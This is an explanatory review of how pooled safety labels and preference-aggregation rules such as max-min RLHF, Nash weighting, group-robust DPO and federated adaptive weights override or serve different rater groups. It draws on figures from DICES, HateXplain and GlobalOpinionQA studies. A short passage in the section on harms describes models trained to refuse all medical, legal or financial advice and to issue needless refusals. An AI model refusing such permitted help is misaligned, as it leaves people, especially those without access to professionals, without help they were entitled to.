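When many people rate the same item, an auditor can see directly where pooling overrides a group's judgement. Win rates and reward accuracies don't show this, because they measure how well the finished model suits the group. Every conversation in DICES has at least 60 ratings, so an auditor can compare each group's judgement of it with the label from the pooled ratings and count the disagreements.

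### The overruled-group count

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply, eight from group A and two from group B. Two raters in group A and both raters in group B call it unsafe. Most of group A therefore judges it safe, while all of group B judges it unsafe. The pooled vote is 4 of 10 for "unsafe", so the label is "safe" and overrules group B. Weighting the groups equally gives (25% + 100%)/2, or 62.5%, for "unsafe". The label becomes "unsafe" and overrules group A instead, but each member of group B now counts four times as much as a member of group A.

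The auditor repeats this for every conversation in the dataset and counts the two kinds of disagreement separately. Suppose a group finds 40 of 100 conversations unsafe and 60 safe, and the pooled label is "safe" for 14 of the 40 and "unsafe" for 4 of the 60. The label overrides the group in 18% of all conversations, but that total conceals the difference between a rate of 35% for conversations the group finds unsafe and only 7% for those it finds safe.

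A pooled label will override a small group's majority verdict more often by chance than a large group's. Suppose every rater has a 40% chance of calling a certain conversation unsafe. In a large pool the label will almost always be "safe". A group of 25 raters will have an unsafe majority about 15% of the time, and a group of nine about 27% of the time, so the label overrides the smaller group nearly twice as often even though the groups don't differ. Counting individual ratings avoids this problem, because on average 40% of each group's ratings go against the label, whatever the group's size. Both the share of a group's majority verdicts and the share of its ratings that the label overrides are therefore worth reporting. The auditor also has to say how ties and "Unsure" answers count.

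### How the pool decides who is overruled

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a DICES conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when they got back. Of 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure, so the pooled label is "unsafe". Majorities of women, men, Gen Z raters and raters from Generation X or older agreed, as did 70% of the 23 Black raters. But only 36% of the 25 white raters called the reply unsafe, so the label overrides the white group's judgement.

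The result depends on who was in the pool. If a pool were 80% white and 20% Black, and each group voted as it did here, about 43% of raters would say "unsafe", so the label would become "safe" and override the Black raters. In a pool of just these two groups, the label switches when white raters make up nearly 60%.

White raters make up only 24% of the DICES-350 pool because Aroyo and colleagues wanted groups of similar size. Counting the raw ratings shows whose judgements a label from this balanced pool would override. To estimate whose judgements a typical American rating team would override, an auditor has to reweight the ratings to match that team's demographic makeup.

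### Agreement within and across groups

In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) come closest to counting the groups overruled in DICES-350. For each conversation, they compared each group's most common answer with the most common answer among all the other raters. They measured the match with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

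They also used alpha to measure agreement between individual raters, within a group and between its members and outsiders. Their group association index is the first figure divided by the second, so it is above 1 when members agree with one another more than with outsiders. If it is below 1, the group's "verdict" doesn't reflect much of a shared view.

The researchers tested whether a figure was unusual for a group of that size by repeatedly shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters and recalculating the figure. In the table, † marks results that were significant only before correction for the number of tests, and ‡ marks those that were still significant after it.

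| Group | Raters | Group's verdict against everyone else's | Within group | With outsiders | Association index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 0.552‡ | 0.145 | 0.159† | 0.908 |
| Black | 23 | 0.796 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.063 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.747 | 0.215† | 0.189† | 1.139† |
| Asian | 21 | 0.740 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.872 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.592 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.916 |
| White men | 9 | 0.446† | 0.218† | 0.173 | 1.262‡ |
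| White women | 16 | 0.663 | 0.114† | 0.152† | 0.752† |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.704 | 0.238† | 0.199‡ | 1.196† |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.543 | 0.073† | 0.134† | 0.540† |
| Men | 47 | 0.800 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.071 |
| Women | 57 | 0.800 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.916 |

White raters' verdicts matched everyone else's least well of the five ethnic groups. Multiracial raters scored almost as low, but 13 randomly chosen raters could easily have done the same. Alpha doesn't record the direction of a disagreement. White men, however, chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one in the whole pool. In this dataset, then, a pooled label probably overrules white men mostly by calling unsafe what they consider safe. (One figure caption in the paper says that white men agree with one another less than other groups do, but the paper's table and discussion say the opposite.)

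Neither gender nor age had a significant effect on its own. An auditor should recount the age groups before relying on the age result, because Aroyo and colleagues report 49 Gen Z raters among the 104, while the breakdown from Prabhakaran and colleagues adds up to 34.

Few of the other differences are statistically reliable. Of the 140 results, from seven measures for each of 20 groups, 32 were significant before correction and six after it. All six concern white raters, white men or Latine women. The test is also one-tailed in whichever direction the result fell, so about 10% of results, or 14, would pass the 5% threshold even if there were no real differences.

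When counting the groups that a pooled label overrules, it matters how much each group's members agree with one another. The nine Asian women raters, for example, agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another, so a label that goes against their majority may still match the views of many of them.

### Modelling overlapping identities

Race, gender and age overlap, and a few unusually strict raters can make a small group look strict. Homan and colleagues addressed both problems with Bayesian multilevel models of all 1,340 DICES conversations and 252 raters. Each model predicts where rater $i$'s judgement of conversation $j$ falls on a scale from safe through unsure to unsafe:

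$$z_{ij} = u_i + v_j + \beta^\top x_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the rater's personal strictness, $v_j$ is how unsafe the conversation seems to people in general, and $\beta^\top x_i$ adds the effects of the rater's demographic attributes. The simplest model left out the demographic terms. A second added race, gender, age and education separately, and a third let the effect of race vary with the other attributes. Some versions also included experts' ratings of how harmful a conversation was.

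With the other attributes held constant, race alone made no clear difference between the main groups, but race combined with gender did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than white men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call one unsafe. This difference might help explain the low cohesion among Asian women in DICES-350, if its single "Asian" category includes both groups.

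The age effect was statistically strong, but the paper gives contradictory accounts of its direction. In the results section, "safe" ratings fall by 35% with each step to an older cohort, but in a figure caption and the discussion, younger raters are more likely to choose "unsafe". The effect can't be cited reliably without refitting the model.

The researchers also suspected that raters of colour react more strongly than white raters to severe harm. When they tested this with the experts' ratings, the evidence was firm only for Indigenous raters, and there were only ten of them. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while white raters' chance rose by 11 percentage points. The researchers also estimated that Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters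 to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference.

Letting the effect of race vary with other attributes hardly improved the model's predictions. The model explained 60.4% of the variation with or without these combinations, counting its terms for individual raters and conversations. The combinations are useful for finding groups to study further, but they are little help in predicting how a particular member of a group will rate.

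### When an expert or a language model sets the label

Companies don't always set safety labels by a vote of raters. In DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority label with one from trust-and-safety experts, and the two differed in 34% of conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30%, and the reverse happened in 4%. A developer who adopts the expert label therefore mostly overrules raters who judged a conversation safe, and white men may be overruled more often than other groups.

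The experts aren't necessarily right in these cases. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* traces disagreements on the same 350 conversations to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons people gave for their ratings. It argues against treating expert labels simply as the truth.

Language models can also supply safety labels. Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, had GPT-4 and four other models rate the DICES-350 conversations and compared the results with the judgements of 112 human raters. GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of people on 48 conversations, about 14% of the dataset, compared with 34% for the experts. It rated 27 conversations safe that the majority called unsafe, and 21 unsafe that the majority called safe. In 17 of the 27, the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a medical, legal, financial or personal question. In 15 of the 21,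 the chatbot had made a biased remark that most people didn't find harmful, or had failed to object to a hateful one.

When the researchers reduced GPT-4's ratings to safe or unsafe, the ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who said "unsafe". That was higher than the median human rater's correlation of 0.51, but lower than the 0.72 for the average of three randomly chosen people.

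Movva and colleagues then looked for differences between ten groups defined by race and gender. Each group's correlation with GPT-4 fell within the range expected from a random set of raters of the same size. But those ranges were wide, so the test could have missed a difference that matters. For Latina women, any correlation from 0.44 to 0.64 would have been compatible with chance. Individuals also varied about as much within groups as across the whole pool.

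Correlations can fail to show that a label overrules a group's majority. Suppose that in every conversation, the share of people who say "unsafe" is 20 percentage points higher in group B than in group A. A judge's ratings will have the same correlation with both groups' shares. But whenever between 30% and 50% of group A say "unsafe", the two majorities disagree, so any label overrules one of them. An audit of an automatic judge therefore needs a count of overruled groups as well as correlations.

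The researchers gave GPT-4 each conversation and asked whether white raters or Black, Asian or Latine raters had found it more unsafe. Its answers were essentially unrelated to the real differences between the groups' ratings. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a newer model would have to pass the same test before an auditor could use it to find conversations that divide groups.

### Scale use or a different sense of severity?

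In some datasets, raters score the degree of harm instead of answering yes or no. Developers then need a cut-off, such as treating 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4 as unsafe. A group that reserves high scores for extreme cases may give a 2 where others give a 3. The cut-off then overrides that group's judgement, even if everyone ranks the items in the same order.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, propose two measures of how a group's scores follow severity. Both need a reference that divides items into safe and unsafe, which can come from experts or from all the raters outside the group. For each score $s$, let $P_s$ be the share of items with that score that the reference calls unsafe. The monotonic precision area rewards a group whose higher scores mean a higher chance of real harm, as the reference defines it. On a scale from 0 to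 4 it is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=0}^{s-1}\left(P_s - \max_{j \le i} P_j\right)$$

with negative results set to 0. The table shows two invented groups.

| Group | $P_0$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ | $P_4$ | Monotonic precision area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Group B tells the extremes apart as well as group A does, but its scores of 1, 2 and 3 all mean the same thing. The other measure, the weighted recall area, is the probability that the group gives a randomly chosen unsafe item a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as failures.

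Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images, with raters grouped by combinations of ethnicity, age and gender. When ratings were compared with the experts' labels, the East Asian and Latine groups had the lowest monotonic precision areas, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When ratings were compared with those of the rest of the crowd, the Black groups scored lowest on both measures. In a separate dataset of online comments, also compared with the crowd, LGBTQ+ people and people for whom religion was important had lower monotonic precision areas.

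The most informative result for an audit is that the groups rank differently against the two references. Black raters' scores followed the experts' idea of severity better than they followed the crowd's, which suggests that these raters and the crowd disagree about what is severe. A low score therefore doesn't show that a group is careless or insensitive to harm. A developer who used the crowd's reference to drop "unresponsive" raters would remove the people whom the pooled label was already most likely to override. The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

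The monotonic precision area doesn't fully separate scale use from perception, because it also falls when a group leaves part of the scale unused. The individual values of $P_s$ are more helpful. If an item rated 2 by one group is as likely to be unsafe as an item rated 3 by another, and both groups' values rise steadily, using a different cut-off for each group may fix the problem. This won't work for a group whose values are flat, such as group B.

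### Majority votes among three raters

Most datasets have far fewer ratings per item than DICES. HateXplain has three for each of its 20,148 social media posts, which raters labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the raters disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts, so a majority label overrides at least one rater on each of those posts.

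Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 (42.6%) had only "hateful" and "offensive" votes. That is moderately more than the third or so that an even spread over the three possible pairs of labels would have produced. Raters who chose different labels for these posts often highlighted much the same words as their reason, which suggests that many had read the post properly but disagreed about where offensive speech becomes hateful.

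Muhumuza and colleagues then trained a classifier on the majority labels. It matched the label on 80% of the posts where raters had agreed and on 58% of the disputed ones. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because a label decided by two votes to one is unstable. If two-thirds of all possible raters favour "hateful", a fresh panel of three would reach the same majority only 74% of the time. More worryingly, when the classifier got a post on the hateful/offensive boundary wrong, its average confidence was still 71%. Developers who see only its predictions would have little warning that people had disagreed.

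HateXplain has no demographic information about its raters, so the study can't show which groups the majority overruled, or whether the dissenters came mainly from any group. Even with demographic labels, three votes per post would be too few to establish each group's view of a post, so an auditor could count only individual ratings.

### From an overruled judgement to a harm

A group can be outvoted on a label without being worse off under the model trained on it. In the lynching example, most white raters hadn't objected to the reply. A model trained on the label "unsafe" would learn to avoid such replies, but few of those raters would miss them.

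A group can also be worse served by a majority label it agreed with. Most raters called some of the chatbot's replies unsafe even though the advice in them looked harmless. If a developer trained a model to refuse all requests for such advice, people who can't easily see a doctor or lawyer might lose the most, even if they had voted with the majority.

When pooled labels often override a group's "unsafe" judgements, its members may get replies that offend or endanger them. They may get needless refusals if the labels often override their "safe" judgements instead. How often either happens depends on what they ask in ordinary use, which DICES doesn't record. Some labels also concern facts, and a group that considers a false medical claim safe isn't necessarily harmed when the label overrides that judgement.

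To find out whether overruling a group does harm, an auditor can train one safety filter on the pooled labels and another on the group's own judgements, then run both on replies to ordinary requests from the group's members. The auditor can show those members the replies that only one filter blocks and ask whether they would rather have received them.

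## Comparing aggregation rules on the same groups

A developer who finds that pooled training serves a group badly can switch to another aggregation rule. Learning whether the switch helps that group, and how much it harms the others, requires tuning models under both rules and comparing them. Several published comparisons change other things along with the rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference the rule caused.

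### Changing only the rule

In a fair comparison, every model starts from the same fine-tuned model and learns from the same raters' choices on the same prompts. The auditor first trains one reward model per group and freezes them all, then tunes one language model for each rule. The runs differ only in the formula that combines the groups' rewards into a single number. Each run gets the same number of training steps and the same number of tries at finding good settings. Otherwise a new method can win just because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

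Using the same $\beta$ in every run can still tune the models by different amounts. The exact solution depends on the reward divided by $\beta$, so a rule that produces rewards half as large keeps the model closer to its starting point, just as doubling $\beta$ would. An auditor could mistake this weaker tuning for an effect of the rule. It is safer to tune a model under each rule at several values of $\beta$ and compare models that have moved equally far from the start, as measured by the KL divergence.

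Two kinds of extra model make the results easier to interpret. A model tuned on pooled choices without group labels shows what the labels contribute. A group's shortfall is how far its score falls below the score it gets from a model tuned for that group alone. The report should list every group's score and shortfall, the lowest score, and the average and the weights used to compute it, ideally over several training runs with different random seeds.

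### How each rule weights the groups

When a small change to the model would help one group and hurt another, each rule in effect takes a weighted average of the two groups' changes in score, but the rules set the weights differently. Suppose the current model scores 0.8 with group 1 and 0.6 with group 2, and the starting model scored 0.5 with both.

| Rule | Weight on group 2 for each unit of weight on group 1 |
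|---|---|
| Average, groups weighted equally | 1 |
| Nash, with the starting model as fallback | 3 |
| Adaptive weights from two federated studies described below | About 7 |
| Max-min | All the weight is on group 2 |

The Nash figure comes from rewriting the product of gains as a sum of logarithms. With $d_g$ as group $g$'s fallback score, the rule maximises

$$\sum_g \log\big(s_g(\pi) - d_g\big)$$

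A small improvement for a group raises this sum by the improvement divided by the group's current gain. The gains here are 0.3 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 2, so the same small improvement raises the sum three times as much if it goes to group 2.

This form also has the practical advantage of not depending on the zero point or unit of a group's rewards, neither of which is fixed. Doubling all of a group's rewards, including the fallback, adds a constant to the group's logarithm, so the best model stays the same. Adding 10 to all of them leaves the logarithm unchanged. Under the average rule, doubling a group's rewards doubles its influence. Under max-min, either change can alter which group counts as worst off.

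The weakness of the Nash rule is that it gives an enormous weight to a group with almost no gain, and its logarithm is undefined for a group at or below its fallback. If the starting model is the fallback, every group begins training with a gain of zero. The developer then has to set the fallback slightly lower, and the size of that adjustment affects the result.

### Max-min training on simulated users

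Chakraborty and colleagues designed MaxMin-RLHF for data without group labels, so its first stage infers the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the model under which that user's recorded choices are most probable. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned users, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

In the second stage, the algorithm scores the current language model with each group's reward model and finds the group with the lowest score. It updates the language model to raise that group's reward, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It then scores all the groups again, and if a different group now has the lowest score, the next update targets that group.

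The groups in the main experiment are constructed preference profiles, with GPT-4 simulating users who followed a one-line instruction. One pair of profiles contrasted answers that an elementary school student could easily understand with answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The other two pairs contrasted concise with very informative answers, and friendly with unfriendly ones. Each profile had 30 users for training and 10 for testing. The sorting stage put every user in the right group after four rounds, but these profiles are close to opposites. Clusters found in real choices may not match age or ethnicity, so an auditor who has demographic labels should use them.

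Chakraborty and colleagues tuned Tulu2-7B, an open model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the untuned model's on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates for the first pair of profiles and each profile's shortfall from the best model in the table.

| Training | School-level profile | PhD-level profile | Equal-weight average | Lower of the two | School-level shortfall | PhD-level shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
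| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% | 58.8% | 57.5% | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% | 50.9% | 44.0% | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% | 51.4% | 48.0% | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 2.7 | 14.9 |

The PhD-level profile scores 45.1% under 10:1 pooling, 52.0% under 1:1 pooling and 60.0% under max-min. The max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of both kinds of user, so it should be compared with the 1:1 pooled model. If so, about 8 of the 15 points between 10:1 pooling and max-min come from the method and 7 from the mix of users.

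Max-min also did better than 1:1 pooling for all six profiles in the three pairs, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. A rule that only shifted weight from one group to another would normally leave one of them worse off, so the gains more likely came from using two separate reward models instead of one. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test a model tuned on the average of the two rewards, so it's unclear from their experiment whether taking the minimum mattered.

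These win rates are also noisy. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The PhD-level profile's win rate even rose from 44.0% to 48.0% when its share of the users fell from a third to a seventh.

The pooled reward model's accuracy shows the effect of imbalance more clearly. With equal numbers of school-level and PhD-level users, the model ranked 67% of the school-level profile's choices correctly and 70% of the PhD-level profile's. When school-level users outnumbered PhD-level users 10 to 1, it ranked 72% and 42% correctly. Chakraborty and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 56.8% for the 10:1 model, which is the macro average, giving both groups equal weight. Weighting the groups by their number of users in the training data would give 69%.

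These results can also be used to compare which finished model each rule would select. Suppose only the four pooled models were available and the real population had ten school-level users for each PhD-level user. The size-weighted average would select the 2:1 model, with 56.5% against 55.6% for the 1:1 model. Max-min would select the 1:1 model, as would the Nash rule with a 50% win rate as the fallback, because only the 1:1 model beats the untuned one for both profiles.

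### When the group in need supplies little data

Max-min training relies on each group's reward model, and a small group's model is trained on few comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* tests what happens as the minority's share of the data shrinks. Its proposed method learns a set of shared traits from all groups' comparisons and gives each group its own weights on those traits, rather than training each group's reward model separately. If all groups dislike wrong answers, for example, the majority's comparisons also help train the minority's reward model to identify them.

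In theory, the error in a group's separate reward model shrinks with the square root of the group's number of comparisons, while the error bound for the shared version depends on the size of the whole dataset. For a group that supplies 1% of the data, the two differ roughly tenfold. But the shared version's bound must be too low for tiny groups, because a group's weights on the traits can be learned only from its own members' choices.

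The experiments again use constructed profiles as groups. In a film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser degree, short. In a school arithmetic task, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, question-led explanations, but both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score on a scale from 0 to 1.

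| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared traits | Arithmetic, max-min | Arithmetic, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The researchers also trained a max-min model on the true scoring formula instead of learned rewards. Its minority score was 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on arithmetic. On reviews with a 1% minority, ordinary max-min training fell 0.218 short of what the same rule achieved with perfect knowledge of the group's preferences. The shared traits reduced the gap to 0.121.

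The arithmetic results are less consistent. Ordinary max-min did better than the shared version when the minority supplied 15% or more of the data. The shared version's score was also highest when the minority was smallest, which is hard to explain except by chance differences between training runs. Both tables of scores cover only the minority, so they don't show how much the majority lost under either method.

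The review results give auditors a reason to test each group's reward model on members left out of its training data before trusting a max-min run. If the reward model is poor, the algorithm may raise the wrong group's reward, or raise the right group's predicted reward without pleasing its members.

### A large group can be the worst off

The max-min rule helps whichever group has the lowest reward, which can be the majority, although developers often assume it helps minorities. Suppose the majority gives response A a reward of 0.5 and response B a reward of 0.3, while the minority gives them 0.6 and 3.0. Max-min picks A, because its lowest reward is 0.5 and B's is 0.3. Choosing A over B raises the majority's reward by 0.2 and lowers the minority's by 2.4.

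According to a lemma in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the group with the lowest reward under max-min is the one whose ideal model has the highest entropy, meaning that its outputs are spread most widely over different responses. A group's ideal model is the one that would be best for that group alone under the KL penalty. In the example, with $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that favours neither response, the large group's ideal model would split its outputs 55/45 and the small group's would split them 92/8, so the large group has the higher entropy and the lower reward.

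That condition doesn't depend on group size. But the lemma requires the groups' rewards to be on a common scale, because adding 10 to all of the large group's rewards leaves its ideal model and entropy unchanged but gives the small group the lowest reward. The lemma is more useful as evidence that group size is the wrong thing to look at than as a method for finding the worst-off group.

An auditor can guard against both problems by applying max-min to normalised scores, which measure each group's improvement as a share of the most it could gain.

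### Raising the weight of groups with high loss

Group Robust Preference Optimization applies the max-min idea to DPO. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start by adding the group's name or description to each prompt. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every group, with the weights summing to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison from the data and note which group it came from.
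2. Calculate the training loss on it, which is high when the model favours the response that the group rejected.
3. Multiply the group's weight by the exponential of that loss times a step size, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the language model on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

Both updates correct for group size, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage merely because the algorithm draws its comparisons less often. Each step multiplies a group's weight, so the weight depends on the group's accumulated loss. With a step size of 0.1, a group whose loss stays 0.4 above another's will have about seven times the other group's weight after 50 steps.

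The researchers' cleanest experiment separates the effect of a group's size from the effect of how easy its preferences are to learn. It uses two invented groups and 300 simulated comparisons, repeated with 20 random seeds. The researchers tested ordinary training, which weights each group's loss by its size, against training that weights the groups equally and against the robust method. When the groups had the same preferences and differed only in size, equal weighting brought much of the benefit. When the groups were the same size but one's preferences were easier to learn, equal weighting changed nothing, while the robust method still lowered the worst group's loss.

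To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues used a small model, Gemma-2B, and GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. Each comparison paired a country's most popular answer with another chosen at random. The researchers used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, because DPO tends to push the model towards always giving the same answer.

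Plots by Ramesh and colleagues show that, over five seeds, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and a higher reward accuracy for the worst-off country than ordinary IPO, and the countries' losses ended up closer together. The two countries that gained weight during training were already the worst off before preference tuning. If the researchers numbered the countries in the order they list them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data of the five.

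Because the model sees the country's name, it can learn a different answer for each country, which is easier than finding one answer that suits everyone. An auditor would have to repeat the test without the name to measure the effect on users who don't state their nationality. Training on each country's most popular answer also treats a 51/49 split the same as a 95/5 split, so dissenters within a country have no influence.

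Using loss to decide which groups need help also has a general problem, because disagreement within a group limits how low its loss can go, just as it limits reward accuracy. A group's average loss can't fall below 0.69 if its members split evenly on every pair of responses, or below 0.33 if they split 90/10. The robust method will keep adding weight to a divided group even when its loss can't go any lower. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss, estimated from a model tuned for that group alone, would turn the loss into a form of shortfall.

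Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the robust objective may be too conservative and can lower average performance, so they offer a setting that balances worst-case performance against the average. They expect the objective to have little advantage over ordinary training when groups have similar amounts of data and similar difficulty.

### Rules compared across countries

Federated training lets groups contribute to one model without handing over their data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) studies a version in which a central server sends the model's answers to every group. Each group returns a reward for each answer, and the server combines the rewards into one number and updates the model with PPO. Only the combining formula changes between runs, so this is close to the fair comparison described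 above.

The groups are the countries in GlobalOpinionQA, and the model is Gemma-2-2B. For each survey question, the model had to either predict the probability of each answer or rank the answers for "a typical group". The prompt didn't name a country, so one prediction or ranking had to suit every country. The rewards measured how closely it matched each country's answers.

The researchers compared the average of the countries' rewards, the minimum and the maximum with an adaptive rule of their own. The adaptive rule keeps a record $h_g$ of how well the model has matched each group so far, and gives group $g$ the weight

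$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}$$

A group gets 2.7 times another group's weight if its record is 0.1 lower, and 7.4 times if its record is 0.2 lower. The server then combines the weighted rewards by taking a logarithm of averaged exponentials, which is almost a weighted average when there are many groups. When the groups' rewards are similar, the server uses the plain average instead.

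The table shows the results for the ranking task with a Borda-type reward, which credits each answer in the right position and gives more credit for the top positions.

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst country | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average and the highest fairness index, but the plain average gave the worst-off country its highest score. These differences are a few hundredths, and Srewa and colleagues give no error margins in their table. Their discussion lists the adaptive rule's worst-country score as 0.61, but the table lists 0.61 as its average and 0.45 as its minimum. On the task of predicting probabilities, with the Wasserstein distance as the reward, the average, minimum and adaptive rules all ended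 with a mean distance of 0.05 and a distance of 0.06 for the worst country, where 0 is a perfect match.

One possible reason the minimum rule did worst for the worst-off country is that the server took the minimum separately for each question, whereas the max-min rule takes the minimum of the groups' averages. Suppose model X scores 0.9 with Chile and 0.3 with Kenya on one question, and the reverse on another, while model Y scores 0.5 with both countries on both questions. Each country averages 0.6 with X and 0.5 with Y, so max-min picks X. The question-by-question minimum is 0.3 for X and 0.5 for Y, so the server would steer towards Y, which is worse for both countries.

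### Why a fairness index can be close to 1

The fairness index is based on the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the groups' scores on each question, their standard deviation divided by their mean. The index is the average over questions of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \text{CoV}^2}$$

It equals 1 when all groups get the same score, whatever that score is. The table shows three invented models on a single question.

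| Model | Country 1 | Country 2 | Average | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The third model has a perfect index and is the worst of the three for both countries. Something similar happened in the federated study. When Srewa and colleagues rewarded the model only for reproducing a country's whole ranking exactly, the fairness index for that measure was 1.00 under all four rules on the probability task, but the model got only about 28% of the rankings right.

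The index also depends on how a study expresses its scores. Converting the first model's similarities of 0.90 and 0.70 to distances of 0.10 and 0.30 lowers the index from 0.98 to 0.80 for the same answers. Because the formula squares the CoV, the index is also insensitive near the top of its range, where a standard deviation of 10% of the mean still gives 0.99.

The index is calculated question by question, so it doesn't show whether the same group always loses. If the first model scored 0.90 and 0.70 on every question, the index would stay at 0.98 even though the second country would always be worse off. Model X from the earlier example gives both countries the same average score, but its index is only 0.80. An auditor who reports a fairness index should therefore also report each group's average score.

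### Adaptive weights for countries and American groups

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extends the same team's adaptive rule. The new rule smooths each group's record over time, so that one bad round doesn't change the weights much, and uses the plain average only when the fairness index reaches 0.99 rather than 0.9. The tests covered countries in GlobalOpinionQA and real demographic groups in OpinionQA, such as Protestants, men and people with incomes above $100,000. The table gives APPA's results, where 1 is a perfect match.

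| Task | Model | Average | Worst group | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, probabilities | Gemma-2-2B | 0.861 | 0.843 | 0.9994 |
| Countries, probabilities | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.848 | 0.834 | 0.9995 |
| Countries, probabilities | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.9996 |
| Countries, rankings | Gemma-2-2B | 0.511 | 0.461 | 0.891 |
| Countries, rankings | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.536 | 0.487 | 0.882 |
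| Countries, rankings | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.442 | 0.429 | 0.821 |
| US groups, probabilities | Gemma-2-2B | 0.872 | 0.842 | 0.9942 |
| US groups, probabilities | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.872 | 0.841 | 0.9940 |

On the country tasks, Srewa and colleagues report that APPA had the highest average and the highest worst-country score for all three models. It improved the score of a worst-off group by up to 28% over the average rule. Differences between countries also narrowed. Before tuning, the index for predicted probabilities was about 0.94, which corresponds to a spread of roughly 26% of the mean, whereas an index of 0.9994 corresponds to about 2%.

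Results for the American groups were more mixed. With Qwen3-0.6B, the minimum rule averaged 0.823 on the probability task, compared with 0.780 for APPA. On the ranking task with Llama-3.2-3B, the minimum rule gave the worst-off group a slightly higher score, 0.294 against 0.285, but APPA had the better average, 0.499 against 0.434. The choice between those two Llama models depends on whether gaining 0.009 for the worst-off group justifies losing 0.065 on average.

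The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Before PPO, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the most popular answer across all groups. For Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the worst-off country's ranking score from 0.434 to 0.329, and training with APPA then raised it to 0.461. That is a gain of 0.132 over the fine-tuned model but only 0.027 over the original, because most of the increase made up for the drop during fine-tuning.

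A plot of individual groups can also omit the worst result. For Gemma-2-2B, Srewa and colleagues plot eight selected American groups. Men score lowest of the eight, at 0.88, but the lowest score across all the groups was 0.842, so the worst-served group isn't in the plot.

A deeper problem is that matches are measured against predicted answers. Not every country answered every question, so the researchers trained a model, PluralLLM, to predict each group's answers from a few examples. They used those predictions both to reward the language model and to score it on held-out questions. If the predictions differ less between groups than the real answers do, a single set of answers will appear to suit every group, and the worst-off group's score will be too high. Scoring the finished models against the observed survey answers, where they exist, would test this.

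### The comparison still to be run

The five studies use "group" in different senses, and none of them collected judgements of the tuned models from members of the groups.

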